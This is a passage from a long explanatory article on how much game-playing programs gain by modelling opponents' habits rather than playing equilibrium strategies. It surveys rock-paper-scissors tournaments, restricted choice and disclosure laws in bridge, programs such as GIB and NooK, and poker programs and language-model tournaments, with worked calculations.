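| Programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, least exploitable version | 2026 | 51 | 25 |

None of these methods matched Greenberg. PopRL came closest, but it had trained against the programs it then faced. In a separate test, Lanctot and colleagues trained a simpler learning program against 33 opponents and tested it against the other ten. It won 120 to 130 points per match, compared with 220 when it trained and played against all 43.

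The least exploitable version of the 2026 method earned little because, according to Hennes and colleagues, its mixture of training opponents gave weak programs little weight. Each new program therefore learned to withstand strong opponents instead of exploiting weak ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so these results don't show how well a current model would do.

### When the field is strong

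Most of the winnings in these tests come from a few very weak opponents. In Lanctot and colleagues' results for each program, two-thirds of Chinchilla's total winnings came from six of the 43, including freqbot2 and the one that always plays rock. Chinchilla lost an average of 8 points per match against the ten highest-ranked programs, so it would have done better against them by playing the uniform strategy.

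The same data limit how much Greenberg could have won from strong opponents. Biopic's largest average loss to any program was 37 points, so Greenberg can have beaten it by at most 37 on average. By the same reasoning, Greenberg can have averaged at most 5 points per match against Iocaine Powder and at most 47 against the other nine programs in the top ten, about a sixth of its average against the whole field.

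Bédard-Couture and Kharma ran a small tournament between their own program, the uniform strategy and four leading types of program from a later online contest. The winner, which works much like Iocaine Powder, won 74% of its matches but only 34.4% of its rounds, compared with 33.1% of rounds for the uniform strategy. Their program came second, partly by playing at random whenever its predictions hadn't been accurate enough.

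A program can win most of its matches with a very small advantage. If scores vary as much as they do under uniform play, an average margin of 17 points in 1,000 rounds is enough to win 74% of matches. Counting matches therefore makes a program look more dominant than counting points does. In the online contest, according to RPS Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the top entries win 80% to 90% of their matches and a random strategy wins about half. Anyone can enter that contest, so the field includes weak programs. *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice* describes about 20 hours spent writing entries, the best of which won 60% to 65% of matches.

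Billings was largely right that the best programs don't depend on a particular field of opponents. Iocaine Powder won both events in 1999, and Greenberg lost almost nothing to any opponent. But desJardins had a point about the weak programs, which account for most of the profit. Against strong opponents, a player should expect to earn little more than equilibrium play would, and may earn less with a poor method of prediction.

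### False habits

Mark Zwicker, another participant in the 1999 discussion, suggested deliberately losing the first 50 rounds to a prediction program by playing an obvious pattern. Once the program had learned the pattern, Zwicker would reverse it and win more than 100 rounds. Zwicker didn't enter a program to test the idea.

The profit from this trick depends on how long the opponent takes to unlearn the habit. A player who chooses rock for 50 rounds against freqbot2 ties the first round and loses the next 49. If the player then switches to scissors, the program keeps playing paper until the player has chosen scissors as often as rock, so the player wins the next 50. After 100 rounds, the player is 1 point ahead, but could have been 100 points ahead by exploiting freqbot2's rule from the start.

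Faking a habit makes more sense against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy until they see evidence of a bias. In rock-paper-scissors, such an opponent can't be exploited until something persuades them to leave equilibrium. Li and Huang's program faced this kind of deception, and a limit on how exploitable it could become prevented nearly all of the losses.

Poker players call a version of this trick "advertising", in which a player lets opponents see a few bluffs so that they will call more often when the player later has strong hands. In the one-bet game, advertising initially loses nothing on average against a caller who calls 2/3 of bets, because a bluff then earns the same as a check. Suppose the bettor bluffs with every losing hand until the caller starts calling every bet. If the bettor then stops bluffing, they earn 1.5 chips per hand, 1/6 of a chip more than at equilibrium,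 until the caller notices the change.

The danger for the bettor is stopping the advertising too late. Once the caller calls every bet, a bettor who still bluffs with every losing hand earns only 1 chip per hand, 1/3 of a chip less than at equilibrium. Each extra hand of advertising therefore cancels the profit from two hands of successful deception.

The opponent also has to see the bluffs, so after a fold the bettor would have to choose to show the cards. Advertising bluffs to someone who already folds too much is counterproductive, because it teaches them to correct a mistake the bettor could exploit.

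### Opponents with a known learning rule

A player who knows how an opponent learns can plan for it without first faking a habit. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) examines play against a program from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul. The program keeps three counts: how often the player stays with their previous choice, how often they change to one that would have beaten it, and how often they change to one it would have beaten. It then predicts that the player will do whichever they have done most often.

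If a player has mostly repeated moves and has just played rock, the program predicts rock again and plays paper. The player can win with scissors, the move that loses to rock. But each time the player makes this kind of switch, the program adds one to its count for it. The player's chance of winning with the same switch in the next round can only stay the same or fall, so the player eventually has to do something else.

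Some learning rules lose very little even to an opponent who knows them. In rock-paper-scissors, a player could always choose rock, always choose paper or always choose scissors. Whatever the opponent plays in a round, one of these strategies wins, one loses and one ties, so their scores over a match add up to zero and the best of them scores at least zero. A learning rule that guarantees a score close to the best of the three therefore can't fall far below zero.

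These are called no-regret rules, and counterfactual regret minimisation applies the same idea to poker. The rule freqbot2 follows has no such guarantee, because its moves aren't random and an opponent can calculate each one in advance. Lanctot and colleagues tested four simple no-regret rules against the tournament programs. The rules won an average of 48 to 67 points per match, and none lost more than 35 on average to any opponent. The best version chose among the three moves and simple strategies such as beating the opponent's last move. It averaged 165 points and lost no more than 16 on average to any opponent.

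The protection is weaker in games that aren't zero-sum. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) showed in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild assumptions, a player can earn about as much from a no-regret learner as by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the learner choose the best response. In a two-player zero-sum game, this amount is only the value of the game. In other games, it can be more than the player would get at some equilibria. In the example of the couple choosing between the opera and a football match, the opera lover could go to the opera every week until the other learned to come along. Economists call this strategic teaching.

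Deng and colleagues also found that a player can sometimes earn even more from learners who favour whichever action has the best average record so far. The player first makes one action perform well for the learner, then changes strategy while the learner still favours it. A stricter no-regret rule prevents this by ensuring that the learner wouldn't have gained much from replacing every use of one action with another.

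### Converging, cycling or never settling

When both players follow a learning rule, their average behaviour can reach equilibrium even though their moves remain predictable. Two copies of freqbot2 both play rock, then paper, then scissors, and repeat this cycle for the whole match. Each plays every move a third of the time, as at equilibrium, and every round is a tie. But anyone who noticed the cycle could win every round against either of them.

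The guarantee for no-regret rules covers only the players' average strategies, so counterfactual regret minimisation outputs an average instead of the last strategy it used. Similarly, the groups of students in Wang and colleagues' experiment drifted in cycles while staying close to uniform play overall.

Learning may also never settle into a regular cycle. Lanctot and colleagues cite a 2002 paper by Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, who found that two simple learners can behave chaotically in some versions of rock-paper-scissors. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in starting conditions lead to very different behaviour later. Even someone who knew both learning rules would therefore need extremely accurate information about the players to predict them far ahead.

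When both players try to predict each other, they are more likely to end up in equilibrium play if the loser is willing to stop predicting. In the 1999 discussion, Andrew Prock recommended using a prediction method while it was winning and switching to random play otherwise. He added that the tournament would be dull if every entrant did this. A player who is being outguessed can always stop the losses by switching to random play, which leaves the opponent nothing to predict.

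Giving up on prediction works only if the player can choose at random, which people find difficult. Language models may need help too. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a prompting method that makes a language model's choices follow the intended probabilities more closely. In its test, the model played 100 rounds against each of ten strong prediction programs. The programs could see both sides' past moves and the model couldn't, but the method still enabled it to defend against their predictions.

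The losing player also has to realise that the losses aren't just bad luck. Over 1,000 rounds of uniform play, luck alone typically moves the score by about 26 points either way. An opponent with an advantage of 3 points per 100 rounds would win by about 30, which is hard to tell from luck. Confirming an advantage of that size from the score takes about 2,800 rounds, so a player could be outguessed for an entire match without good reason to change strategy.

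## What is a known habit worth in bridge?

A rock-paper-scissors player can always fall back on random play, but a bridge defender who did so would confuse their partner as well as the declarer, because the two defenders rely on each other's cards for information. Partnerships therefore agree on habits in advance, and the laws of bridge require them to disclose these agreements to their opponents. Much of the opponent model is public before play begins, so the remaining question is how much a player can gain by discovering the rest.

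### Clues from bids, cards and pauses

When play begins, the declarer can see 26 cards and has to work out where the other 26 are. The first evidence comes from the bidding. Suppose one defender, West, has shown seven hearts, which leaves two for the other defender, East. West then has six cards in the other suits and East has eleven, so a missing queen in one of those suits is with East about 65% of the time. A pass is also evidence. If a defender passed at the start of the auction and has since played an ace and two kings, a missing queen is probably in the other hand, because most players with all four cards would have bid.

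The declarer can learn more from the defenders' choice of leads. *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) describes a no-trump contract in which the declarer must win 12 of the 13 tricks. West takes a trick with the ace of diamonds, then leads a small club. One more trick would defeat the contract, so West would probably not have risked leading a club while holding the queen, and the declarer can place that card with East.

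A defender who plays an unnecessarily high card is often signalling an even number of cards in the suit, and the declarer can read the signal as easily as the other defender can.

A pause suggests that a player had something to think about. Under *Law 73* (2024), opponents may act on that inference at their own risk, but the player's partner must carefully avoid taking advantage of it. Poker players can fake a tell, but a bridge player may not pause to mislead, for example by hesitating before playing their only card in a suit. If a player had no bridge reason to pause and could have known that pausing might help, the tournament director adjusts the score for an opponent who drew the wrong conclusion.

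The World Bridge Federation's *Changes to the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge* revised Laws 73 and 89, effective January 2024. Law 89 lets officials use statistics to support a charge of cheating. They can find wrongdoing if a player's manner correlates significantly with the cards that player held, and looking for such a correlation is a form of opponent modelling.

### Restricted choice

Some of the most useful evidence comes from cards that a defender could have played but didn't. Suppose South is the declarer and has nine spades between the two hands, with the ace, king, ten and nine in the dummy. The defenders have the queen, the jack and two small spades. South leads a small spade, West plays a small one, the dummy plays the ace, and East plays the queen. South leads another spade and West plays the last small one, so only the jack is missing.

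South can play the king or the ten from the dummy, and the wrong choice loses a trick. The king captures the jack if East has it, while the ten wins if West has the jack, because West has already played to this trick. Playing a lower card in the hope that a missing higher one is in a particular hand is called a finesse.

East started with either the queen alone or just the queen and jack. Before play, the chances of these holdings are 6.22% and 6.78%. They differ because the other 22 unseen cards can be dealt in 646,646 ways if West has three spades and East one, and in 705,432 ways if they have two each, a ratio of 11 to 12. On these figures alone, the king would seem slightly better, with about a 52% chance.

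But an East with only the queen had to play it, while an East with queen-jack could have played either card. If East chooses evenly, half of the queen-jack hands would have produced the jack instead. Take 34 typical deals in which East has one of the relevant holdings:

| East's spades | Deals | East drops the queen | East drops the jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen alone | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Jack alone | 11 | 0 | 11 |
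| Queen and jack | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The queen drops 17 times, and the finesse wins in 11 of those cases, or 64.7%. The same is true when the jack drops. Bridge players call this restricted choice, the principle that a card is more likely to come from a hand that had to play it. Alan Truscott first discussed the reasoning in a bridge magazine, and Terence Reese presented it as a general principle in a 1958 book.

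### How much a predictable defender gives away

The calculation depends on an opponent model, because it assumes that East plays the queen and jack equally often when holding both. Let f be the fraction of the time that East plays the queen from that holding. When the queen drops, the finesse wins on 11 of the 34 deals and playing the king wins on 12f. Playing the king is better only if f is above 11/12, or 91.7%. When the jack drops, playing the king is better only if f is below 1/12, or 8.3%.

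| How East plays queen-jack | South always finesses | South plays the king after a queen and finesses after a jack |
|---|---|---|
| Queen half the time | 64.7% | 50.0% |
| Queen 75% of the time | 64.7% | 58.8% |
| Queen 95% of the time | 64.7% | 65.9% |
| Always the queen | 64.7% | 67.6% |
| Always the jack | 64.7% | 32.4% |

A defender who always plays the queen gives up 2.9 percentage points to a declarer who knows it. A defender who plays the queen between 8.3% and 91.7% of the time gives up nothing. For example, even if South knew that East plays the queen 75% of the time, South could do no better than finesse every time.

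Such a habit is still equilibrium play, since every frequency in that range is an equilibrium strategy for East in this small game. The one-bet game had no such range, because the bettor's equilibrium strategy left the caller exactly indifferent between calling and folding. Here the finesse is clearly better than the king at even odds, and East's habit has to be extreme before the king becomes the better play.

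East has less freedom to favour one card if South has another way to win the trick. Suppose a play in another suit works 60% of the time, but South can't try both that and the finesse. If East plays the queen from queen-jack 75% of the time, the finesse wins 55% of the time after a queen and 79% after a jack. South should therefore play the other suit after a queen and finesse after a jack, which raises the overall chance of success from 64.7% to 67.6%. Here East's habit is harmless only if the queen is played from queen-jack between about 39% and 61% of the time.

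Without that option, South's success rate drops from 64.7% to 50% if South expects East always to play the queen but East chooses evenly. The possible loss is five times the possible gain, so South needs to be more than five-sixths sure of the habit before using it.

How much evidence that takes depends on what South believed beforehand. If South thought East was equally likely to always play the queen or to choose evenly between the queen and jack, three queens in a row are enough. If South thought every frequency of playing the queen was equally likely, it takes eleven. A particular defender has exactly queen-jack in fewer than 7% of such suits, so seeing eleven examples would take about 160 suits. Other pairs of touching cards, such as king-queen, would also provide some evidence.

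The gain is small for the amount of observation required. East has one of the relevant holdings on about 19% of deals with this suit, so knowing that East always plays the queen gains a trick about once in 177 such suits. At three no trumps, the difference between nine tricks and eight can be 450 points. Team matches convert that to 10 International Match Points (IMPs), on a scale that reduces the effect of large results. Even if the extra trick always decided such a contract, the habit would be worth less than 0.06 IMPs per suit of this kind. Ginsberg (2011) estimates in *GIB* that the world's strongest players have an advantage of about 0.5 IMPs per deal over other experts.

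### Falsecards and psychic bids

A falsecard is a card played to mislead an opponent about the rest of the player's hand. Varying the choice from queen-jack is a mild example, because it keeps South from telling a doubleton from a lone honour. A psychic bid deliberately and seriously misdescribes a hand, such as opening one spade on a weak hand with only two spades. Opponents with most of the high cards might then miss a contract they could have made.

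Deceptive bids and card plays are the closest things in bridge to a poker bluff. Law 73 permits them as long as the player doesn't reinforce the deception with a mannerism or an unusual pause, and no concealed partnership understanding protects it.

The bluffer's partner may believe the psychic bid and raise spades to a hopeless level, and the bluffer can't explain what has happened. A falsecard in defence carries a similar risk. A defender with an ace often uses their partner's signals to decide which round to play it on, so a signal meant to mislead the declarer about the number of cards in a suit can cause the partner to play the ace too soon.

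Deception is therefore least risky when the partner has little left to decide. A defender with nearly all of the defence's high cards can falsecard freely, since the other defender will rarely win a trick. Playing either card from queen-jack is usually safe too, because the partner seldom needs to know which honour is left.

### Agreements that the opponents may see

A partner who knew about a psychic bid could avoid the damage, and the disclosure rules guard against this. Law 40 of the Laws of Duplicate Bridge, *Partnership Understandings*, requires every partnership to make its agreements available to its opponents, whether the partners discussed them or developed them through experience. Organisers can require each pair to list its methods on a system card, which opponents may normally consult before the auction and whenever it is their turn to bid or play.

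An opponent can also ask what a bid or card means. The reply must include anything special the player knows from partnership agreement or experience, but not inferences from general bridge knowledge. If a pair withholds required information and this harms the opponents, the director can adjust the score.

Players may depart from their announced methods without warning, as long as their partner has no more reason than the opponents to expect it. They don't have to admit it afterwards. But repeated departures create an implicit understanding between the partners, which they must disclose. If a player often makes psychic bids in the same situation, the opponents are therefore entitled to know what the partner knows about the habit.

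Bridge's disclosure rules leave less for an opponent modeller to discover than in poker, where nobody has to reveal how often they bluff. Mainly individual style and judgement stay private. If East always plays the queen from queen-jack and West has come to rely on it, the natural reading of Law 40 is that the opponents are entitled to know. If West has never noticed the habit, South has to discover it by watching East's play.

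Disclosing how they play hurts bridge defenders more than it would hurt an equilibrium poker player, because defenders need to signal to each other and the declarer can read every signal.

In the early 1980s, the mathematician Peter Winkler proposed a way around this problem. His encrypted signals keep the agreement public but make each signal's meaning depend on a fact that only the defenders know. Suppose South's bidding has shown exactly five spades and the dummy has three. The defenders have the other five, so one of them has an odd number and the other an even number. Each defender can tell who has which by counting their own spades, but South knows only the total.

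The defenders could agree that a high card is encouraging if West has the odd number of spades and discouraging if East does. Even after reading this agreement on their system card, South has only an even chance of interpreting the first signal correctly. South can be sure of the signals only after learning which defender has the odd number, either from how the spades divide or from a signal whose meaning has become obvious.

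Law 40 allows organisers to ban special agreements of this sort. The American Contract Bridge League has barred encrypted signals from its ordinary tournaments.

### Programs that imagine every card face up

Ginsberg introduced the bridge program GIB in 1998. To choose a card, it follows three steps:

1. Deal the unseen cards at random many times, usually 50, keeping only deals that fit the bidding and the play so far.
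2. For each card it could play, work out how many tricks would follow on each deal if all four players could see every hand.
3. Play the card with the best total result.

GIB makes some use of its opponents' choices in the first step. It rejects deals on which they would have bid differently, given its information about their methods. It also gives some deals more weight than others. For example, if a defender with the king should have played it 80% of the time and didn't, GIB puts the odds at 4 to 1 that the defender doesn't have it.

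One of Ginsberg's tests gives a rough value for information about the opponents' methods. GIB solved 100 of 180 problems in declarer play. With more time, a larger sample of deals, and written explanations of the opponents' bids and opening leads, it solved 116. Ginsberg reports that the three changes helped about equally, so the explanations accounted for around five of the 16 extra solutions. In a card-play contest at the 1998 world championships, GIB finished twelfth against 34 of the world's best players.

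The weakness is in the second step. Suppose GIB can make its contract either by guessing which defender has the queen of spades or by a sure play that works wherever the queen is. It could also put off the guess for a trick. GIB analyses each imagined deal with all the cards visible, so a postponed guess always succeeds there. It therefore rates postponing as highly as the sure play and chooses between them at random. In real play the postponed guess is right only half the time, so GIB loses a quarter of these contracts when it could have made them all.

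Frank and Basin (1996), in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, treated bridge card play as a two-player zero-sum game and looked for equilibrium strategies. Their work on this kind of search identified two sources of error. One is strategy fusion, in which a program plans to play differently on deals it won't be able to tell apart, as it does when it postpones a guess.

The other error is non-locality, where the best play in one position can depend on what would have happened in another. Cazenave and Ventos illustrate it with three possible deals. A defender chooses whether the declarer reaches position A or position B. In B, the declarer can win only on the first deal. In A, one play wins on the first deal and another wins on the second and third. A program that evaluates A alone will choose the play that wins on two deals. But a defender who can see all the cards will then choose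 A on the first deal and B on the others, so the declarer will lose every time. The other play in A would win on the first deal.

The αμ algorithm compares whole plans by the deals on which each would win. To address strategy fusion, it requires the declarer to choose the same card on deals that look alike. Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave instead postpone the point in the search at which the program treats all the cards as visible. On single-suit problems, a program can do better than the textbooks. In *Combining Knowledge and Search to Solve Single-Suit Bridge*, Frank, Basin and Bundy (2000) report that their program found errors in 3% of an expert author's solutions.

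αμ still assumes that the defenders see everything. Ginsberg defends this assumption on the grounds that defenders signal to each other and that, from the fourth trick onwards, human defenders make fewer mistakes than human declarers. It is a cautious model, much like the worst-case opponent in poker. But it makes deception worthless, since nobody can fool a player who sees all the cards. Ginsberg acknowledges that human declarers often set problems that exploit the defenders' lack of information, and that experts avoid bids that would reveal too much. *A Defense Model for Games with Incomplete Information* proposes instead that each opponent plays as well as possible given what they actually know, which would give a falsecard some value.

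GIB's bidding shows the opposite danger, of trusting a model that underestimates opponents. The program predicts how an auction will continue by consulting a database of about 3,000 bidding rules. Ginsberg imagines a gap in the database that makes GIB predict that everyone will respond foolishly to a bid of seven diamonds. GIB would then bid seven diamonds often, expecting mistakes that real opponents wouldn't make. One of Ginsberg's remedies is to keep GIB's bids close to those the database recommends. This is a form of limited deviation, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum result.

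### NooK and later programs

In March 2022, NooK, a program from the French company NukkAI, outscored eight world champions at bridge (Brogan, *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players*). There was no bidding, and NooK and the champions each played against other computer programs rather than each other, after which the organisers compared their results (Vanian, 2022, *Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games*).

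Noam Brown, who helped to build Pluribus, objected that NooK had skipped the hardest part of bridge and that adaptable humans are much harder opponents than a fixed program. The fixed opponents matter most for opponent modelling, because a player who found a habit in them could have exploited it for the whole event without them adjusting. The result is good evidence that NooK plays the cards well, but it doesn't show how NooK would cope with opponents who were studying it.

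In September 2026, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* reported on bridge programs that handle both bidding and play. Averaged over five development runs, the version that searched possible continuations won 60% of the time against the version without search. This average rose to 72.5% with a larger search budget but fell to 66.5% with the largest.

One of those runs produced a program with a problem like the one Ginsberg imagined. Its bidding rules rewarded naming a suit and didn't limit how high the auction could go, so it kept bidding up to 13-trick contracts it couldn't make. With search, the program beat a simpler version of itself at least 77.5% of the time, but it lost more than 5,000 points per deal to WBridge5, an established bridge program.

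Loki kept a record of how each poker opponent had played earlier hands. Neither GIB nor αμ does this at bridge, and the other well-known bridge programs don't seem to either. They model the opponents' published methods or assume ideal defence. The programmers' priorities are understandable, because a habit like always playing the queen is worth little. Learning East's habit would gain one trick in 177 suits, while teaching GIB to recognise a postponed guess would save one contract in four when that problem arises.

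## Which approach has won at poker?

Equilibrium-style programs hold the best record against professional poker players. Programs that adapt to their opponents have done better against players with strong habits, but mostly in small games or in tournaments with weak entrants. No reliable test has compared both approaches against the same mix of opponents at full-sized no-limit hold'em, so every match result depends heavily on who was playing, and also on luck.

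### How many hands a result needs

In *SpinGPT*, Maugin and Cazenave (2025) trained a language model on 320,000 decisions that Maugin had made as a professional player. They matched it against Slumbot, the program that won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition. After they added a fix to stop it going all-in too often, the model won by 13.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 30,000 hands. The 95% margin of error was 12.9, so its true advantage could have been from 0.5 to 26.

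This margin shrinks with the square root of the number of hands. With the same amount of luck, it would be over 200 big blinds per 100 hands after only 100 hands. Reducing it to 5, the win rate a strong professional aims for, would take about 200,000 hands, or 1,000 hours at 200 hands an hour.

Very short matches are therefore weak evidence in games of this kind. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Reasoning*) built a program for Liar's Poker, a bidding game about hidden digits, and tested it over 100 hands against two expert players at a time. It finished ahead, but the researchers acknowledge that a player with no advantage could easily have done the same.

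Tournament organisers reduce the effect of luck with duplicate deals, in which the players play a set of hands and then replay the same cards with the seats swapped. Suppose the first player in the one-bet game bets on three winning hands in a row, and the opponent calls every time. The first player wins 9 chips. In the replay the opponent holds those winning hands, and the first player calls twice and folds once, losing 8. The first player's net gain is 1 chip instead of 9. Even that chip may be luck, if the first player was using a mixed strategy that chooses at random between calling and folding.

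Duplicate deals also work less well in long hands, because the two players soon take different actions and face different decisions with the same cards. A second method, AIVAT, adjusts the score for luck after the match. Using it requires knowing the exact strategy of at least one player.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) used AIVAT to test language models against a near-equilibrium program from GTO Wizard, which sells poker training tools. Each model played 5,000 hands. GPT-5.4 won 29.1 big blinds per 100 hands in actual chips. Averaging over all the hands the opponent could have held, instead of only those it actually held, cuts this to 5.5. GPT-5.4 had also gained 9.6 from lucky cards and 13.8 from lucky random choices by the opponent. Subtracting both leaves a loss of 17.8, more than three times what a strong professional hopes to win.

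According to Provost and colleagues, the adjustment gives the same precision with a tenth of the hands.

### The programs that beat professionals

The main evidence for equilibrium play comes from four programs. Cepheus (Bowling and colleagues, 2015) nearly solved heads-up limit hold'em. Even a perfect opponent would win almost nothing from it, so no match record is needed to show its strength. The other three played no-limit hold'em, where nobody could calculate how much a perfect opponent would win, so the evidence for them comes from matches against people.

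| Program | Opponents | Hands | Win rate, big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack (2017) | 33 professionals, heads-up | 44,852 | 49 |
| Libratus (2017) | 4 heads-up specialists | 120,000 | 14.7 |
| Pluribus (2019) | 5 professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 | 10,000 | 4.8 |

DeepStack, from a team led by University of Alberta researchers, won at about ten times the rate a strong professional aims for, but only 11 of its 33 opponents finished the 3,000 hands asked of them. Libratus, by Brown and Sandholm, faced much tougher opponents over 20 days in January 2017 and won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. If luck mattered as much as in the SpinGPT match, the margin of error would be about 6 big blinds per 100 hands, less than half its win rate.

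None of the three built a model of each opponent. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) points out that programs of this type play each hand without using what happened in earlier ones. Libratus did learn something from its opponents. Each night, it worked out better replies to bet sizes that the professionals had been using and that its own strategy handled poorly. This repaired weaknesses in its own strategy without looking for any in theirs.

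Pluribus, also by Brown and Sandholm, played at six-player tables. Its luck-adjusted win rate was 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands with a standard error of 2.5, so the 95% range is roughly zero to 10. In a second test, single professionals each faced five copies of Pluribus. The copies won 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 1.5. Maugin and Cazenave note that one top professional finished roughly even with the program.

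This is good evidence about practice, but no theorem guarantees the result. Equilibrium play guarantees nothing with more than two players, and a strategy learned by playing against copies of itself, as Pluribus's was, need not do well against strangers. Pluribus still did well against the professionals, who had 12 days and prize money as a reason to look for a weakness but didn't find one big enough to beat it.

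Part of the explanation may be that six-player hold'em seldom involves six players for long. Dewey and colleagues observe that most players fold in the opening round, leaving two to play out the rest of the hand. A strategy that handles two-player situations well will therefore get most of the important decisions right. The result might not carry over to a game where everyone stays in, and Pluribus wasn't tested in one.

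These matches also don't show how much an adaptive program could have won from the same professionals. DeepStack won 49 big blinds per 100 hands, which suggests that its opponents were making large mistakes. A program that modelled them might have won more, but it would have had at most 3,000 hands against each person and might have spent most of them learning.

### Total winnings or elimination

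The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which ran from 2006 to 2018, gave programs a better chance to gain from adapting to their opponents. Each program played duplicate matches, typically of 3,000 hands, against every other entrant, and could remember earlier hands within a match. The organisers ranked the programs in two ways.

One ranking added up each program's winnings against the whole field. The other worked by elimination: the organisers removed the program with the lowest total, recalculated everyone's winnings without it, and repeated this until they had a winner. A field of three invented programs shows how the rankings can disagree:

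| Program | Against Steady | Against Hunter | Against Novice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | – | 2 | 20 | 11 |
| Hunter | −2 | – | 60 | 29 |
| Novice | −20 | −60 | – | −40 |

Hunter wins on total winnings because it takes so much from Novice. Under elimination, Novice drops out first, and Steady then beats Hunter. A program can win on total winnings by exploiting weak entrants, but elimination favours programs that are hard to beat once those entrants have gone. Because of this difference, the University of Alberta group entered separate versions of its program, Hyperborean, in the two events.

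Some of the best evidence for adapting to opponents in total-winnings events came after the events themselves. In 2013, members of the Alberta group calculated that a limit hold'em program would have won the 2011 total-winnings event by choosing among several robust responses during a match, based on how well each seemed to be doing. Ganzfried and Sandholm's opponent modeller won nearly twice as much as equilibrium play did against two weak entrants.

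The potential gain was much smaller among the best programs. The leading programs of 2016 were almost even in matches against each other, although Lisý and Bowling found that all of them were highly exploitable in principle.

Provost and colleagues say the competition ended partly because its computing limits no longer suited programs that search during a hand. Their near-equilibrium program, which does search, beat Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands in 2022. It won by computing a closer approximation to equilibrium, without modelling Slumbot.

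### AlphaExploitem

Murgoci and colleagues' program, AlphaExploitem, receives the full record of an opponent's past hands and learns from experience what matters in it and how to use it. Loki and its successors relied on statistics that their designers had chosen.

It uses transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to process the record in two stages. The first stage turns each completed hand, including all the bets and any cards that were revealed, into a list of numbers. The second compares these lists across the session to summarize how this opponent plays. Separate parts of the network process the cards and the betting in the current hand, and the program combines their outputs with the summary to give a probability for each action.

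During training, it played sessions of 100 hands against three groups:

- The strongest earlier versions of itself, which taught it to play soundly.
- Biased opponents that the researchers had designed, such as one that always calls and one that raises at almost every chance.
- A wider selection of its own past versions, including flawed ones, for variety.

Murgoci and colleagues tested the program at Kuhn's three-card poker and Leduc hold'em, against the designed opponents from training and others it had not played before. They also tested the same trained program with its record of earlier hands hidden. The table shows average winnings in big blinds per 100 hands. The last column shows the average that a best response to each opponent would earn.

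| Game and opponents | Equilibrium | AlphaExploitem, history hidden | AlphaExploitem, history visible | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, from training | 41 | 54 | 110 | 153 |
| Leduc, new | 53 | 52 | 116 | 192 |
| Kuhn, from training | 8 | 9 | 38 | 41 |
| Kuhn, new | 4 | 3 | 10 | 20 |

At Leduc poker, AlphaExploitem made 60% of the possible profit from opponents it had never met, compared with 28% for equilibrium play. This is unusually good evidence for opponent modelling because the program was also tested while its record of earlier play was hidden. Without that record, it did no better than equilibrium against new opponents, so its advantage against them came from using what it had seen earlier in the session.

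The two approaches differ most when equilibrium play gains little or nothing from the opponent's habits. One Kuhn opponent bets or calls only with a king. Equilibrium play breaks even against it, while a best response wins 25 big blinds per 100 hands. A cautious Leduc opponent lost 3 big blinds per 100 hands to the equilibrium strategy and could have lost 60.

AlphaExploitem lost slightly to an equilibrium opponent at both games. Murgoci and colleagues treat this as a sign that exploitation hasn't weakened its basic play. The result only partly supports that, because an equilibrium opponent doesn't adapt to exploit habits, so the test doesn't measure how much AlphaExploitem would lose to an opponent that did. AlphaExploitem has no limit on that loss, unlike Li and Huang's program, which calculates its worst case and caps it.

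The new opponents were also fairly similar to those used in training. Several were milder versions, such as one that raises 75% of the time instead of 95%, and almost all kept the same strategy throughout. Kuhn and Leduc are tiny games, so 100 hands cover a large share of the possible situations. Murgoci and colleagues expect that designing a useful range of biased opponents would be harder for Texas hold'em.

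### Language models in Game Arena

The largest recent test at full-sized poker used general-purpose language models. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, ran a heads-up no-limit tournament among ten leading models of early 2026 on Kaggle, a data science competition website. Each pair played 20,000 hands with duplicate deals, for a total of 900,000 hands.

The organisers tried to encourage opponent modelling. They divided play into blocks of 100 hands and gave each model a written record of every earlier hand in the block. They also revealed both players' cards after every hand, even after a fold. They instructed the models to play a game-theory-optimal strategy by default and to deviate only to exploit the opponent's tendencies.

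The table shows how the models played before any shared cards appeared. The last two columns give the big blind's response when the small blind raised.

| Model | Win rate, big blinds per 100 hands | Raises as small blind | Folds to a raise | Re-raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.6 | 92% | 8% | 35% |
| o3 | 29.7 | 87% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4 | 27.1 | 95% | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6 | 88% | 23% | 12% |
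| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.8 | 89% | 14% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.5 | 72% | 34% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 79% | 24% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | 53% | 44% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | 84% | 23% | 31% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 98% | 21% | 18% |

GPT-5.2 was the clear winner. It won most of its matches against all nine opponents, and its 95% range of 40 to 54 doesn't overlap with any other model's. GPT-5 mini lost more than the 75 that a player would lose by folding every hand.

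The models' re-raising rates ranged from 6% to 57%, so they weren't all playing the same near-equilibrium strategy. An opponent who notices such differences can gain a lot from them. Suppose the small blind raises to 2 big blinds with a weak hand, planning to fold if the opponent re-raises. The raise costs another 1.5 big blinds, and if the opponent folds immediately, the small blind wins the 1.5 already in the pot. If the opponent calls, the pot grows to 4 big blinds.

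Gemini 3 Pro folded 44% of the time and seldom re-raised. At those rates, and ignoring later betting, the raise beats folding if the weak hand recovers just 9% of the pot after a call. Against GPT-5.2, the hand would have to recover 56%. An opponent should therefore raise with almost anything against Gemini 3 Pro and be much more selective against GPT-5.2. When Gemini 3 Pro does re-raise, the opponent can safely assume it has a strong hand.

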